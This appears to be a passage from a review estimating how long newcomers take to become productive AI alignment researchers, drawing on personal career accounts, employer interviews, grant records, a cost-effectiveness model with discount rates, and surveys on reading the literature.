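A year's funding isn't always enough to get a steady job, as *Prometheus's Shortform* shows. Prometheus had planned since 2015 to work on AI, took a computer science degree to prepare, and left a cybersecurity job in the autumn of 2022 with a Long Term Future Fund grant for a year of study. ChatGPT came out two months later and brought a crowd of new applicants. At least a year after quitting, Prometheus had done temporary work for an underfunded organisation and reached final interviews at large labs, but had no steady job. Rejection emails typically mentioned 400 to 700 applications per job, which Prometheus takes to mean a chance of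 0.25% at best per application. That estimate assumes all applicants are equally good, but someone who reaches final interviews is well ahead of the average.

### Where other newcomers' months went

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, by a senior software developer, gives the second most detailed record of hours, after Bailey's. At the start of 2022, the developer planned to spend six months on the transition and get a research engineering job at an AI lab that year. War broke out between Russia and Ukraine in February, and the developer emigrated that summer while studying. Reading scientific papers in English was slow. The developer also spent too long reading an alignment curriculum and taking notes, and now recommends splitting time 60/40 between theory and practice rather than 90/10.

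In 2023 the developer joined AI Safety Camp and put 453 hours into one project over 10 to 12 months, or about ten hours a week. The team eventually got a paper into a NeurIPS workshop, but the developer thinks they should have published what they had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. The UK's AI Safety Institute later paid a bounty for an evaluation that took about three weeks to build. The developer rates that outcome above taking part in MATS or ARENA, which both took far longer. More than two years after the plan was supposed to end, the developer was still working independently.

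Some newcomers lose months trying to answer a question about the field itself. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* is by someone who had spent a year on contract at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long argued that most alignment research is not on track to work. When the contract ended one September, the writer set out to decide whether the institute was right by reading, thinking and talking to people, with a deadline at the end of the month. The writer missed the deadline and got less and less done over the next two months.

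The writer got unstuck by setting the question aside for a while and applying for any training in empirical work. They spent a month at ARENA, working ten hours or more a day, and developed their half-formed ideas into a workable experiment by discussing them with other participants. A researcher in the same building helped build a first version in a weekend. The writer then led four part-time mentees on the project through the SPAR programme, and during a second round of SPAR that summer found a job as an AI cybersecurity researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The whole route took less than a year, but the writer had already done a year of paid work in the field. The writer also led a team before getting the job, which is the reverse of the usual order.

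Applying takes time as well. Möhn sometimes needed a week for one application, and says this distracted him badly from research. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time move into AI safety that began in March 2025. Its writer spent the first two months mainly reading, and prioritised applications for about seven months before turning to unpaid work on existing projects, with an international treaty in mind rather than technical research. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes the longest wait of this kind. Its writer left software in early 2023 after five years as a developer, took a master's degree to work on AI policy, and applied to every related government job and to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. A year after a summer placement in government, the writer had not had one interview and stopped.

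Applying to a programme can also be training. In *August Recap 2025*, Montoya (2025) reports spending about 18 hours in one week on an application to MATS, whose outcome he did not yet know. Montoya, a data scientist who had decided to change careers only that July, spent the time reproducing a published interpretability result, finding and fixing an error in his version, and adding his own experiments. In the same month he worked through much of ARENA's material and began a part-time master's degree, for which he summarised nine papers.

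Two people moved quickly. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) describes taking a sabbatical to study AI safety and, within six months, publishing three small pieces of work and abandoning several other projects. *How I made my career choices* describes about a year and a half of trying out different kinds of work while learning. The writer went from a PhD in AI safety to the seventh MATS programme and its extension, briefly led an independent research group, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then joined the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Because the writer was already a doctoral student in the field, the 18 months don't include the time it took to reach that point.

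| Account | Background | Clock starts | Time reported | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey | Software engineer, 3.5 years | Grant, mid-2022 | 5 months (about 430 hours) to a MATS place; nearly 18 months to a job | Job at the UK task force |
| Möhn | Computer science degree | April 2016 | 4 years, 9 months of it funded | None; left the field |
| Kross | Programmer with a computer science degree | Not given | Hoped for 1–2 years more in May 2023 | Still in another job |
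| Prometheus | Cybersecurity | Autumn 2022 | At least a year | Temporary work only |
| *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* | Senior developer | Start of 2022 | 453 hours on one project; more than 2 years in all | Workshop paper and a bounty |
| *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* | A year on contract at MIRI | End of contract | Less than a year | Research job in AI security |
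| *How I made my career choices* | PhD candidate in AI safety | During the PhD | About 18 months | Research posts |
| BorisTheBrave | Not given | Start of 2025 | Up to 6 months | Small published results |
| Montoya | Data scientist, 2 years | July 2025 | About 2 months | Waiting to hear from MATS |
| *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (policy) | Developer, 5 years | Early 2023 | About 3.5 years | No interview; stopped |
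| *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (policy) | Recent graduate | March 2025 | 9 months or so | Unpaid project work |

### What eleven accounts can settle

Bailey's account shows that someone can go from almost no machine learning to a research programme in under six months, and Möhn's shows that four years of effort may not lead to a job. In the technical accounts, the time to a first research job ranges from less than a year, for someone with a year's experience in the field, to more than four years. The upper limit is unknown because several of the writers had not yet found a job or had stopped looking.

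An average of these cases would mean very little, because people's reasons for writing about their careers are connected with how those careers went. Bailey wrote his first post because at least three people had asked him about his grant, and newcomers tend to ask such questions of people who have received one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 newcomers find a research job within a year, and that 5% of those 100 write about their experience but only 1% of the other 900 do. Readers would then find five accounts from people who got jobs and nine from people who didn't, which suggests a success rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%. The bias could also run the other way, if people in demanding new jobs have no time to write while those who stop want to explain why.

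At least seven of the eleven writers came from software, security or data work, and most were aiming at empirical research, so their accounts are of little use for estimating how long it takes to become a Connector. Professionals much further into their careers may also experience the move differently. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with such people, 13 of whom called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made.

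The writers' explanations need even more caution than their dates. Möhn changed his mind about his case several times within a year. On the day he published, he put funding first among his explanations. Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. In April he wrote that a mentor should have told him to study for a year or two without any projects. By December he thought that projects might have been fine if he had kept them in one area. Each explanation is plausible, but he had no way to test them against each other.

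Comparing two newcomers doesn't show why one found a job and the other didn't. Bailey and Möhn both began with a computer science degree and little machine learning. Bailey studied first, with tutors, and got a job, while Möhn went straight into projects and didn't. But Bailey also started six years later, when MATS existed, and was willing to move from Brisbane to Berkeley and then London. Bailey and Prometheus are a closer match, since the same fund paid both to study in the second half of 2022. Bailey had a job in the field by the end of 2023, while Prometheus still had none after at least a year. The difference might be due to their skills, the jobs they applied for or luck, and the two accounts don't show which.

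Möhn regrets studying too little machine learning, while the senior developer regrets spending too much time reading about alignment. Bailey's experience fits with both, because he learned to build and train models first and picked up the mathematics as he needed it. Three people agreeing in hindsight is weak evidence that this order is faster, but it is a sensible way for someone with an engineering background to start.

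Accounts like these are better at showing where time can go. In five of the nine technical cases, the writer spent months finding out what kind of research to do. Bailey moved from evaluations to interpretability and back, the former MIRI contractor stalled for three months, and the Arcadia researcher describes a year and a half of testing fit. Möhn moved from one area to another, and the senior developer chose a speciality late. These months don't fit neatly under reading, technical skills or mentoring, and none of the five writers recorded how many hours they took.

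## What organisation leaders, funders and modellers estimate

People who hire, fund or train alignment researchers have seen many newcomers succeed and fail, so their estimates don't depend on which researchers chose to write about their careers. But they are generalising about types of people, and they rarely say what starting point they count from or what the newcomer could do by the end.

### Interviews in early 2024

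In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each half an hour to two hours long, with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders, policy experts and others. They published a single synthesis, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held each view. It also mixes interviewees' statements with the writers' own conclusions, which matters most for the claims about time.

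| Claim | About whom | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring from outside the field "can still require six months or more of upskilling" | Iterators | The writers, drawing on the interviews |
| There is often a long lead time before impactful work | Connectors | The writers |
| Study and experiments alone do not fully develop the conceptual skills | Connectors | Interviewees, repeatedly |
| Organisations often hire people with little exposure to AI safety, and it works | Amplifiers | The writers, drawing on the interviews |
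| It usually takes years to develop the skills for a meaningful contribution | Newcomers in general | The writers, explaining how MATS selects |

The six-month figure comes from a passage that uses the interviews to rank which types are easiest to find and train, so it probably reflects something employers said. The figure is loose, because "can" means that some people need less and "or more" sets no upper limit. It also applies to people with earlier careers, since according to the source Iterators have almost always proven themselves in another field first, often as very productive engineers.

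yams and colleagues made the claim about years to explain why MATS, whose research phase lasted ten weeks at the time, looks for applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". The 90% is a figure of speech, and many scholars needed an extension before they had results, so treating the ten weeks as the last tenth of a 100-week path, a little under two years, gives an unreliable estimate. MATS relies on selection, which gives it a reason to believe that training is slow, but it has also watched more people attempt the transition than most employers have.

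Interviews about hiring suggest that the time to a first job depends a lot on the employer, and that a good engineer or manager could be ready for one job long before another. Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Almost every role there required excellent software skills. Small organisations also wanted Iterators but would accept people with only some experience. Organisations approaching 20 staff needed people to manage projects and other people. Several of them wanted an Amplifier with good research taste but would accept one without it, since their existing leaders could supply it.

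Connectors had the worst prospects, because small organisations usually form around one founder's ideas and had little use for a second person with an agenda. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, replied that there were plenty around whose ideas weren't very good. Connectors also need to argue with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare, so waiting for those conversations is part of the time they take to become competent. MATS, whose scholars rated compulsory reading lower than optional reading, decided to treat the programme as a residency for Connectors and let them direct their own development.

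Interviewees disagreed about which types the field would need in future. That is a reason to be careful with the six-month figure, which describes the hiring market in one season.

### What employers wanted later

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most worked on technical safety and a few on governance. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and does not estimate how long a newcomer takes to become competent, but his account of hiring explains why someone who has learned a great deal may not have a job.

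According to Teichman, senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, and each can mentor only so many people before the quality suffers. An organisation with money to hire may therefore be unable to train anyone. It looks for people who need very little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute immediately. (Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.)

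If this is right, researchers now have to be closer to independent before they get their first research job. In an easier market, a junior researcher could be hired after basic training and become independent at work, with a salary and a supervisor. When employers hire only independent researchers, people have to do that learning through fellowships, grants and private study. The measured time to a first job then gets longer even if people learn as fast as before. Interviewees thought AI coding tools were raising the bar for junior engineers, which would also lengthen the time to a first job.

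It is hard to judge from outside whether someone can work independently. Employers put more weight on having worked with the candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had, than on interviews, credentials or even publications. Three-month fellowship projects were often too short to judge independence, so some organisations asked for ways to assess people over longer periods. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research.

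These requests are compatible because they test different things. Four weeks may be enough to tell whether someone works well with a particular team. Finding out whether a researcher chooses sensible questions without help takes longer, because the first few months of a project often follow a plan that the mentor approved at the start. A fellow who does 12 weeks at MATS and then an extension of 6 to 12 months gives employers 9 to 15 months of work to judge. That is the time needed to recognise independence, and the researcher might have been independent for most of it.

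At the large AI companies, some safety work consists of building research ideas into products without making the models worse at anything else. Teichman reports that this takes senior software engineering skills, which typically take years in industry to develop, and that companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. Most of the training for these jobs happens before a person has any connection with alignment.

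BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covers technical research, policy and communications. The hiring managers wanted people who cared about the risks of AI and could own and lead work independently. They did not insist on years in the field, since few people have five years of direct experience. They would accept a strong record of similar work elsewhere, whether from a long career or a few impressive projects.

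BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. As a course provider, it is likely to see the problem this way. The course would also suit some of its illustrative profiles much better than others. A senior engineer who has shipped good code in demanding jobs might need little more than an understanding of the risks. The research lead profile describes a recognised expert with publications and a strong professional network, which no short course provides. BlueDot says it combined several organisations' answers to make the profiles, so they don't set minimum requirements for any actual job.

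The managers BlueDot interviewed were willing to accept a track record from outside the field, while those Teichman interviewed put most trust in references from safety researchers whose judgement they knew. An experienced professional who already has the skills may therefore still need to work for some months with someone who can vouch for them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of public evidence gathered in April 2026, treats BlueDot's interviews as confirming those by MATS. The agreement is some support, but there are few organisations to ask and both groups may have spoken to the same ones. The review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. That is about seven or eight times 80,000 Hours' estimate of how many people were working on the problem in 2022, and most will need supervision from senior researchers, who are in short supply. The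 review also warns that many sources on hiring are out of date or unreliable.

When a reader asked how accurate MATS's 2024 interviews had proved, the reply was that nobody had formally assessed this either, but that the interviews seemed to have been right about the general direction.

### What six months of funding means

Funders have to specify a length of time because they pay by the month. The Long-Term Future Fund (which paid for Bailey's study) publishes short descriptions of most of its grants, and these show what it was willing to fund. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report on 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues cover the next 11 months, when the fund paid out 141 grants.

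In the second list, 14 grants with a stated length were for studying for technical alignment work, moving into it or testing one's suitability for it. Nine were for six months and the other five for two to five months. The six-month grants ranged from $1,739 to $70,000, so they can't all have funded the same number of focused hours. Some probably supported part-time study or people in cheaper countries. According to Zhang and colleagues, applicants usually write the grant descriptions themselves, so the descriptions show what applicants planned to do.

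Some of the plans were ambitious. One grant in the earlier list provided $70,000 for someone to spend six months writing an overview of current alignment research and beginning to contribute to it. Taken at face value, that plan implies that a person could go from surveying the field to contributing to it in half a year.

The Long-Term Future Fund also gives six-month grants to people who have finished studying. Its *The grant decision boundary* describes lightly fictionalised applications close to the line between acceptance and rejection, including one for a six-month stipend of $60,000 to *continue* independent safety research. One of the fund's guest managers has described the usual arrangement as about six months to try out alignment research, with more support for people who seem to be doing well. Six months is therefore better understood as the time until the fund reassesses someone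 than as its estimate of how long anyone needs.

The lists show that some grantees received more funding after that. Bailey received $79,120 in June 2022 and, a year later, $50,000 for six months on the interpretability project with Joseph Bloom. Another grantee received $48,084 in August 2023 for six months of study and supervised research, then $42,460 in October to work with a professor. A third received money to continue studying interpretability after finishing MATS. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, during which he and his team published well-regarded results on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a model. Estimating how long newcomers take from the length of a single grant would leave out most of these careers.

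Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's managers, wrote in a note on Bloom's own grant that working at an organisation is generally more productive than independent research, and that he had encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs. He recommended the grant because the jobs were competitive and Bloom might not get one. For people in that position, part of a grant pays for the time they spend doing research while waiting for a job.

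Few grant outcomes have been published. Zhang and colleagues follow up a few grants, including nine months of tuition support for a master's student who graduated a term early, produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. They caution that these grants are probably not typical. One fund manager later spent no more than 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants and found at least 14 doing relevant work. The manager's definition of relevant work extended beyond AI safety, and a quick search can't show when these people became useful or what they would have done without the money.

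The fund also became more selective over time. It accepted 37.4% of applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover and 19.3% in the next. Bergal estimates that the stricter standard of early 2023 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. Even if someone published results for the early grantees, they might not apply to the later, more heavily selected ones.

Larger funders have funded these programmes despite the lack of data. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on them in total. It adds that Kairos, which supports organisers of university AI safety groups, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

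### Putting a price on delay

A few people have tried to calculate what a newcomer's future research is worth, and for that they had to make assumptions about time explicit. The most detailed attempt is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from July 2023, with companion models for professionals. The Center, which does research and runs training programmes, built the models to help it choose between programmes. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is:

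- a year of research labour, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks;
- by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning research community;
- on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from fooling a model;
- at the peak of the scientist's productivity, with all the work done now;
- by somebody who stays in the AI profession.

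The Center scales other people's work up or down from this standard. It gives a year's work by a professor a weight of 10, and by an engineer or a PhD student a weight of 0.1. In symbols, the expected value of one participant is

*s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *s* is the weight for the person's role, *a* is ability, *h* is the amount of research done, *r* its relevance, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* the discount for lateness and *q* the probability of still being in the profession after *t* years. A programme's benefit is this value with the programme minus the value without it, added up over everyone who takes part.

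The Center illustrates the method with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years, and each then has a 2% chance of working as a research scientist until year 60. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total. This first version does not discount later research, so a year of research in the 2070s counts as much as one now.

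The full model assumes that research loses 20% of its value for every year it is late, so *d*(*t*) = 0.8ᵗ. That change alone reduces the ten students' total from 11.6 research years to about 0.57. If they also have to finish a PhD before beginning useful work in year eight, the total falls to 0.15. The six extra years of training alone remove nearly three-quarters of the value.

The Center's own rough estimate is eight years from the summer before the third year of an undergraduate degree to the end of a PhD. That allows two years to finish the degree and six for the PhD, which is the top of the four-to-six-year range that 80,000 Hours gives. The model also includes several points at which people can drop out. They have to pursue safety research seriously, perhaps through an internship, get into a leading PhD programme, and find a position at a strong research institution. Some find such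 a position without a PhD.

The Center for AI Safety bases the 20% discount rate on how research subfields grow. New subfields in machine learning often expand exponentially, so somebody who joins when there are three researchers can influence the direction far more than somebody who joins when there are 300. The Center thinks that if work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. It also considers a 30% rate plausible, and says the rate should be higher if advanced AI will arrive sooner. Others expect the most valuable safety work to need more advanced models than exist today, which could make later research worth more. The Center replies that researchers can already study forms of deception and power-seeking in existing models.

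Delaying a researcher's whole career by *t* years reduces the value of each year's work to (1 − *δ*)ᵗ of what it would have been, where *δ* is the chosen annual discount rate. At a rate of 20%, a three-year delay leaves 0.8³, or about 51%, of the value.

| Career begins later by | Value left, losing 20% a year | Value left, losing 30% a year | Value if later research gains 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
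| 6 months | 89% | 84% | 110% |
| 1 year | 80% | 70% | 120% |
| 3 years | 51% | 34% | 173% |
| 8 years | 17% | 6% | 430% |

At the Center's rate, a year of research done today is worth about six years done eight years from now. Sam Holton, who worked on the outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, used the same rate when a reader asked how the camp compared. He valued ten years of research at about four and a half discounted years, and said a three-year delay before newcomers enter the field would halve the total.

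If the value of research falls by 20% a year, a three-year delay leaves 51% of a career's original value, provided the career keeps its full length. If research stops being useful after a fixed date, a late starter also loses years at the end. The same delay then leaves 45% if that date is ten years away and 27% if it is five years away.

The discount also affects whether a long training is worth it, as a comparison between an engineer who can contribute in six months and an undergraduate who will finish a PhD in eight years shows. The Center values an engineer at 0.1 of a scientist and a new PhD graduate at 0.67 on average, given their chances of becoming an engineer, a scientist or a professor. It also counts PhD students as 0.1, and added in replies to readers that midway through the PhD they are about half as productive as they will be at their peak. If both people stay in the field and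 work on equally relevant topics, at a 20% discount the engineer's career is worth about 0.40 research years and the student's 0.61. At 30%, the engineer's career is worth more, at 0.23 compared with 0.17. The two careers are worth the same at a little over 25%, which is within the range the Center finds plausible.

The Center warns readers against taking its numbers literally. It calls the assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says that staff filled in most of them second-hand after a moment's thought, then adjusted them for consistency and to reflect disagreements between staff and outside practitioners. A reader who looked through the published code found every ability setting equal to one and could not see where a tenfold ability advantage in the comparisons came from. Disagreement about which topics are relevant matters more than these problems. The Center estimates that two reasonable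 views on relevance could change a programme's benefit a thousandfold, far more than the factor of two from a three-year delay.

Timing matters more when the model compares different kinds of people. Adjustments for productivity, attrition and delay reduced the estimated benefit about fiftyfold for two of the four student programmes, and about seventyfold for a third, whose participants were still at school. The reduction was only about twentyfold for a university group that included PhD students, who start their research sooner. For programmes aimed at working researchers, the Center for AI Safety found a reduction of about fourteenfold. These adjustments all depend on assumed career curves. The model also counts only research labour, so it would leave out the benefit of an Amplifier making ten other people more productive.

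### Whether "six months" and "years" conflict

Much of the gap between these estimates comes from different starting points. The Iterator who needs six months or more already has years of engineering experience, while the student in the Center's model has not finished a first degree. Counted from the same age, the engineer's figure would include the rest of a degree and several years of work, and the two estimates would be closer.

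The estimates also use different thresholds for competence. After six months of upskilling, an Iterator may be useful to a team that already has an agenda, a codebase and a list of experiments. The employers Teichman interviewed wanted someone who could choose the experiments. The same person could reach the first threshold in six months and need two more years to reach the second, so a short estimate and a long one could both be correct. A Connector may have no equivalent of the first threshold, because there is no demand for partly trained people to originate research agendas.

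In their report on the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues write that a technically able person can become useful relatively quickly, but also that most people need years to contribute meaningfully. They can't have meant only Connectors by "most people", because they thought employers most wanted Iterators, and they themselves planned to admit more Iterators. The two statements are consistent if a meaningful contribution requires more than being useful, or if the years include the earlier engineering career. The report doesn't define either term, so choosing between these readings is a guess.

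Bailey took five months to get a place at MATS, close to what yams and colleagues say an Iterator might need, but he took about another year to get a job. Judging by this rough test, six months is a fair estimate of how long a capable engineer takes to become worth mentoring, but too short for finding a research job, especially if employers have since become less willing to train people.

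## Time spent finding and digesting the literature

Jay Bailey put about 430 hours into his first five months, but he didn't say how many of them he spent reading. Other newcomers also leave this out. No known survey has asked them how long they took to find or read alignment research, so any figure has to come from indirect evidence.

Newcomers spend time finding out what literature exists and reading it. They also need time to notice when writers use different words for the same idea, or the same word for different ideas, and to learn which ideas people have already tried and dropped. Abandoned ideas may be the hardest to look up, because people write more readily about new ideas than about ones they have given up on. Research debt, the extra work that poor explanation leaves to readers, makes all of this slower.

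### What there is to find

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect the field's writing from every kind of source. By that spring they had about 6,060 items.

| Kind of writing | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the Alignment Forum | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Preprints on arXiv | 707 | 12% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 10% |
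| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | 8% |
| Newsletter summaries of other work | 420 | 7% |
| Other papers and reports | 372 | 6% |
| Books | 23 | under 1% |

The Alignment Forum is a curated site where researchers post ideas and comment on one another's. Papers of any kind made up less than a fifth of the collection. At 20 minutes per item, reading the whole collection would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Nobody needs to read it all, but a newcomer doesn't yet know which parts to skip.

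Which literature a newcomer can skip depends on the kind of research they want to do. Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to map forum posts and preprints by similarity, then divided the map into five clusters. Theoretical work, including work on the foundations of alignment and on human values, tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on agents and language models tended to appear as preprints. In 2022, a future engineer could therefore have ignored much of the forum, but a future theorist who searched only for papers would have missed a lot of important work.

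The theorist did have the advantage that fewer people wrote the material. The five most prolific writers account for up to 45% of the items in the foundations cluster, but only about 13% in the cluster on language models. Joint work may count more than once, so the true shares are probably a little lower. Someone could get to know a good part of the foundations literature by following a handful of people.

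Even a team trying to find every alignment paper missed many. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their count of preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, and suspected gaps in their collection, which they had extended by hand from a 2020 bibliography. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section. It picked out 4,621 more, over six times as many as they had collected by hand. Many of these were probably not about alignment, since the program ranked an alignment paper above a related non-alignment paper only about three times in four. But if a quarter of them were relevant, the team had missed more papers than it had found by hand.

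The number of papers has grown quickly since then. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers accepted at the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025, reports that the share on safety grew 13-fold and that 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the mainstream conferences rather than the ethics ones. The study doesn't cover forum posts, so it doesn't show whether papers now outnumber them. Someone starting empirical work in 2026 has far more papers to sift through than someone who started in 2020, though most of them are in the obvious places to look.

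Newcomers can also use other people's searches. *A brief overview of AI safety alignment orgs fields*, a list of research up to the end of 2022, took its compiler a little over 40 hours, mostly spent looking into organisations they already knew. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a much bigger annual map. Its compilers went through every alignment preprint on arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and spent about two hours on each entry. It has about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023, partly because the compilers searched harder.

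A newcomer who finds an up-to-date map of the literature can skip most of the 40 hours. But Kirchner and colleagues warned that descriptions of such a fast-growing field might become inaccurate soon after publication. Anyone relying on the 40-hour list today would miss more than three years of work.

### How long the reading takes

BlueDot's introductory course is listed at 30 hours and AI Safety Fundamentals' at five hours a week, both including discussion as well as reading. An undated list called *Recommended Resources* gives a time for each item, and the first six, which introduce the subject, total five and a half hours. So a newcomer can get a basic picture of the field in one full-time week, or a month and a half of evenings.

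Learning enough to contribute takes longer. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* claims that a person can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year. That is 520 hours at 20 hours a week for six months, or 2,080 hours at 40 hours a week for a year. The claim comes with no data, and it covers learning some mathematics and basic machine learning as well as reading alignment writing. It is meant to discourage people from spending several years on courses or degrees before they begin. A commenter objected that many researchers who have made important contributions do have PhDs, and that being able to engage with existing research may not be enough to improve on it.

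Daniel Filan (2022), in *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources*, tried to find out which material helps most. Filan makes AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, and hid his involvement in the survey so that people would rate the podcast honestly. The survey, run in June and July 2022, asked respondents which of 24 resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on. They rated the usefulness of each of those from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and how likely they would be to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a professional.

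Of the 139 people who described themselves, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 already did paid technical alignment work. Only 99 people's ratings were usable, partly because a survey error spoiled the answers of anyone who pressed the back button.

| Resource | Everyone | Trying to enter the field | Paid researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
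| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 or less |
| Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 or less |
| Rob Miles's videos | 2.7 | under 2.7 | 2.8 |
| AXRP podcast | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| AI Alignment Newsletter | 2.5 or less | under 2.7 | 3.2 |

Most of the activities with the highest average ratings involved other people. Books and podcasts reached more respondents but helped each of them less. Dividing Filan's totals by his averages suggests that about 64 people had listened to the 80,000 Hours podcast and about 35 had talked to researchers at a conference. Asked what they would recommend to newcomers, professionals rated the Fundamentals course highest (3.7), followed by Rob Miles's videos, which explain alignment to a general audience (3.4). Newcomers gave those two the same scores. They rated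 the bootcamp even higher, but it received only two ratings.

The ratings are seriously flawed for estimating time because they ignore how long each resource takes. AI Safety Camp lasts months and a video lasts minutes, yet both have a maximum score of 4. Videos might well have scored highest if respondents had rated usefulness per hour. Selection may also have raised the camp's score. The results support the weaker conclusion that newcomers who have a course group or a researcher to talk to find this more useful than reading alone.

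The nearest thing to data on reading time comes from researchers already in the field. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, from the same project as Kirchner's collection, gives the answers of 22 people in 2022. Reading was among the activities that took up most of their time, along with discussion, writing and brainstorming. Only two of the published answers estimated the share of time spent reading, one at about 10% and the other at 20%. The person who gave the 20% figure spent 50% of their time programming experiments and warned that the figures varied wildly from week to week. Both estimates are guesses, and the survey's organisers used GPT-3 to summarise the written answers. Newcomers presumably read more than this, since researchers mostly have to keep up with a field they already know.

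### Different names for the same idea

One respondent to the workflow survey wanted a tool for checking whether someone else had already had the same thought "with different names for everything", and expected it to save a lot of time spent working out what other people had already worked out. Another got little from reading unless it dealt with something they had already been thinking about. The survey had no question about how many hours people lost, so the evidence for this lost time is a few people's complaints.

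The complaints are believable given how the field writes. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment has not settled on a single dominant approach, and that two texts in the same cluster may use quite different methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, and the two communities disagree about what "alignment" means, so someone who searches for the word has to work out which sense each paper uses. The 2025 review's search for "alignment" also returned papers about sequence indexing.

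*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* advises readers not to assume that confusion is their own fault, since the text may be unclear, the writer may not fully understand the idea, or the claim may be wrong. Asking someone is often the quickest way to find out. The same article rates talking as about ten times better than posting comments, and in Filan's survey every group gave conversations an average of at least 3.1. But one respondent to the workflow survey, who found discussing ideas the most valuable activity, spent less than 2% of their time on it because they lacked a network. A newcomer without a network has to make sense of the literature alone, which takes longer.

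### The same few first ideas

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist who was training about a dozen people at MATS in summer 2022, argues that newcomers lose years because they don't know what others have tried. He describes this as a tentative personal impression.

Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as by interpreting another model's internals, pointing out problems in its plans or helping design an aligned system. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they stop appearing. Those with a taste for theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. Wentworth's first idea was a variant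 of that.

Wentworth thinks that most people take about five years to get from their first idea to work that is plausibly useful. They get there faster if they look for holes in their own plans or argue with a group that looks for them, and philosophers are unusually quick. People are slower if they work on a single approach without asking whether it is the right one, which he expected to be a particular problem at organisations committed to one agenda. He had spent about five years on related problems before he started on alignment, and estimates that this saved him three or four years, so the preparation took longer than the time it saved.

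Wentworth's MATS group spent the summer on exercises meant to speed up their learning. In one, participants proposed solutions, broke them and patched them. In another, they spent two days learning to predict Wentworth's objections to a plan, then a day predicting those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the field. Wentworth judged that the programme took about three years off the median participant's path to competence. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, starting three years sooner would roughly double the value of each person's career.

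This would be a remarkable result, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Wentworth ran the training and judged the outcome himself, by comparing participants' project ideas with those of typical people three years further along. Participants who had just spent two days learning what he would say were likely to bring him ideas that he found mature. He partly answers this by saying that several of them disagreed with him and could predict that he would disagree with them. He provides no follow-up on whether they went on to do useful work sooner.

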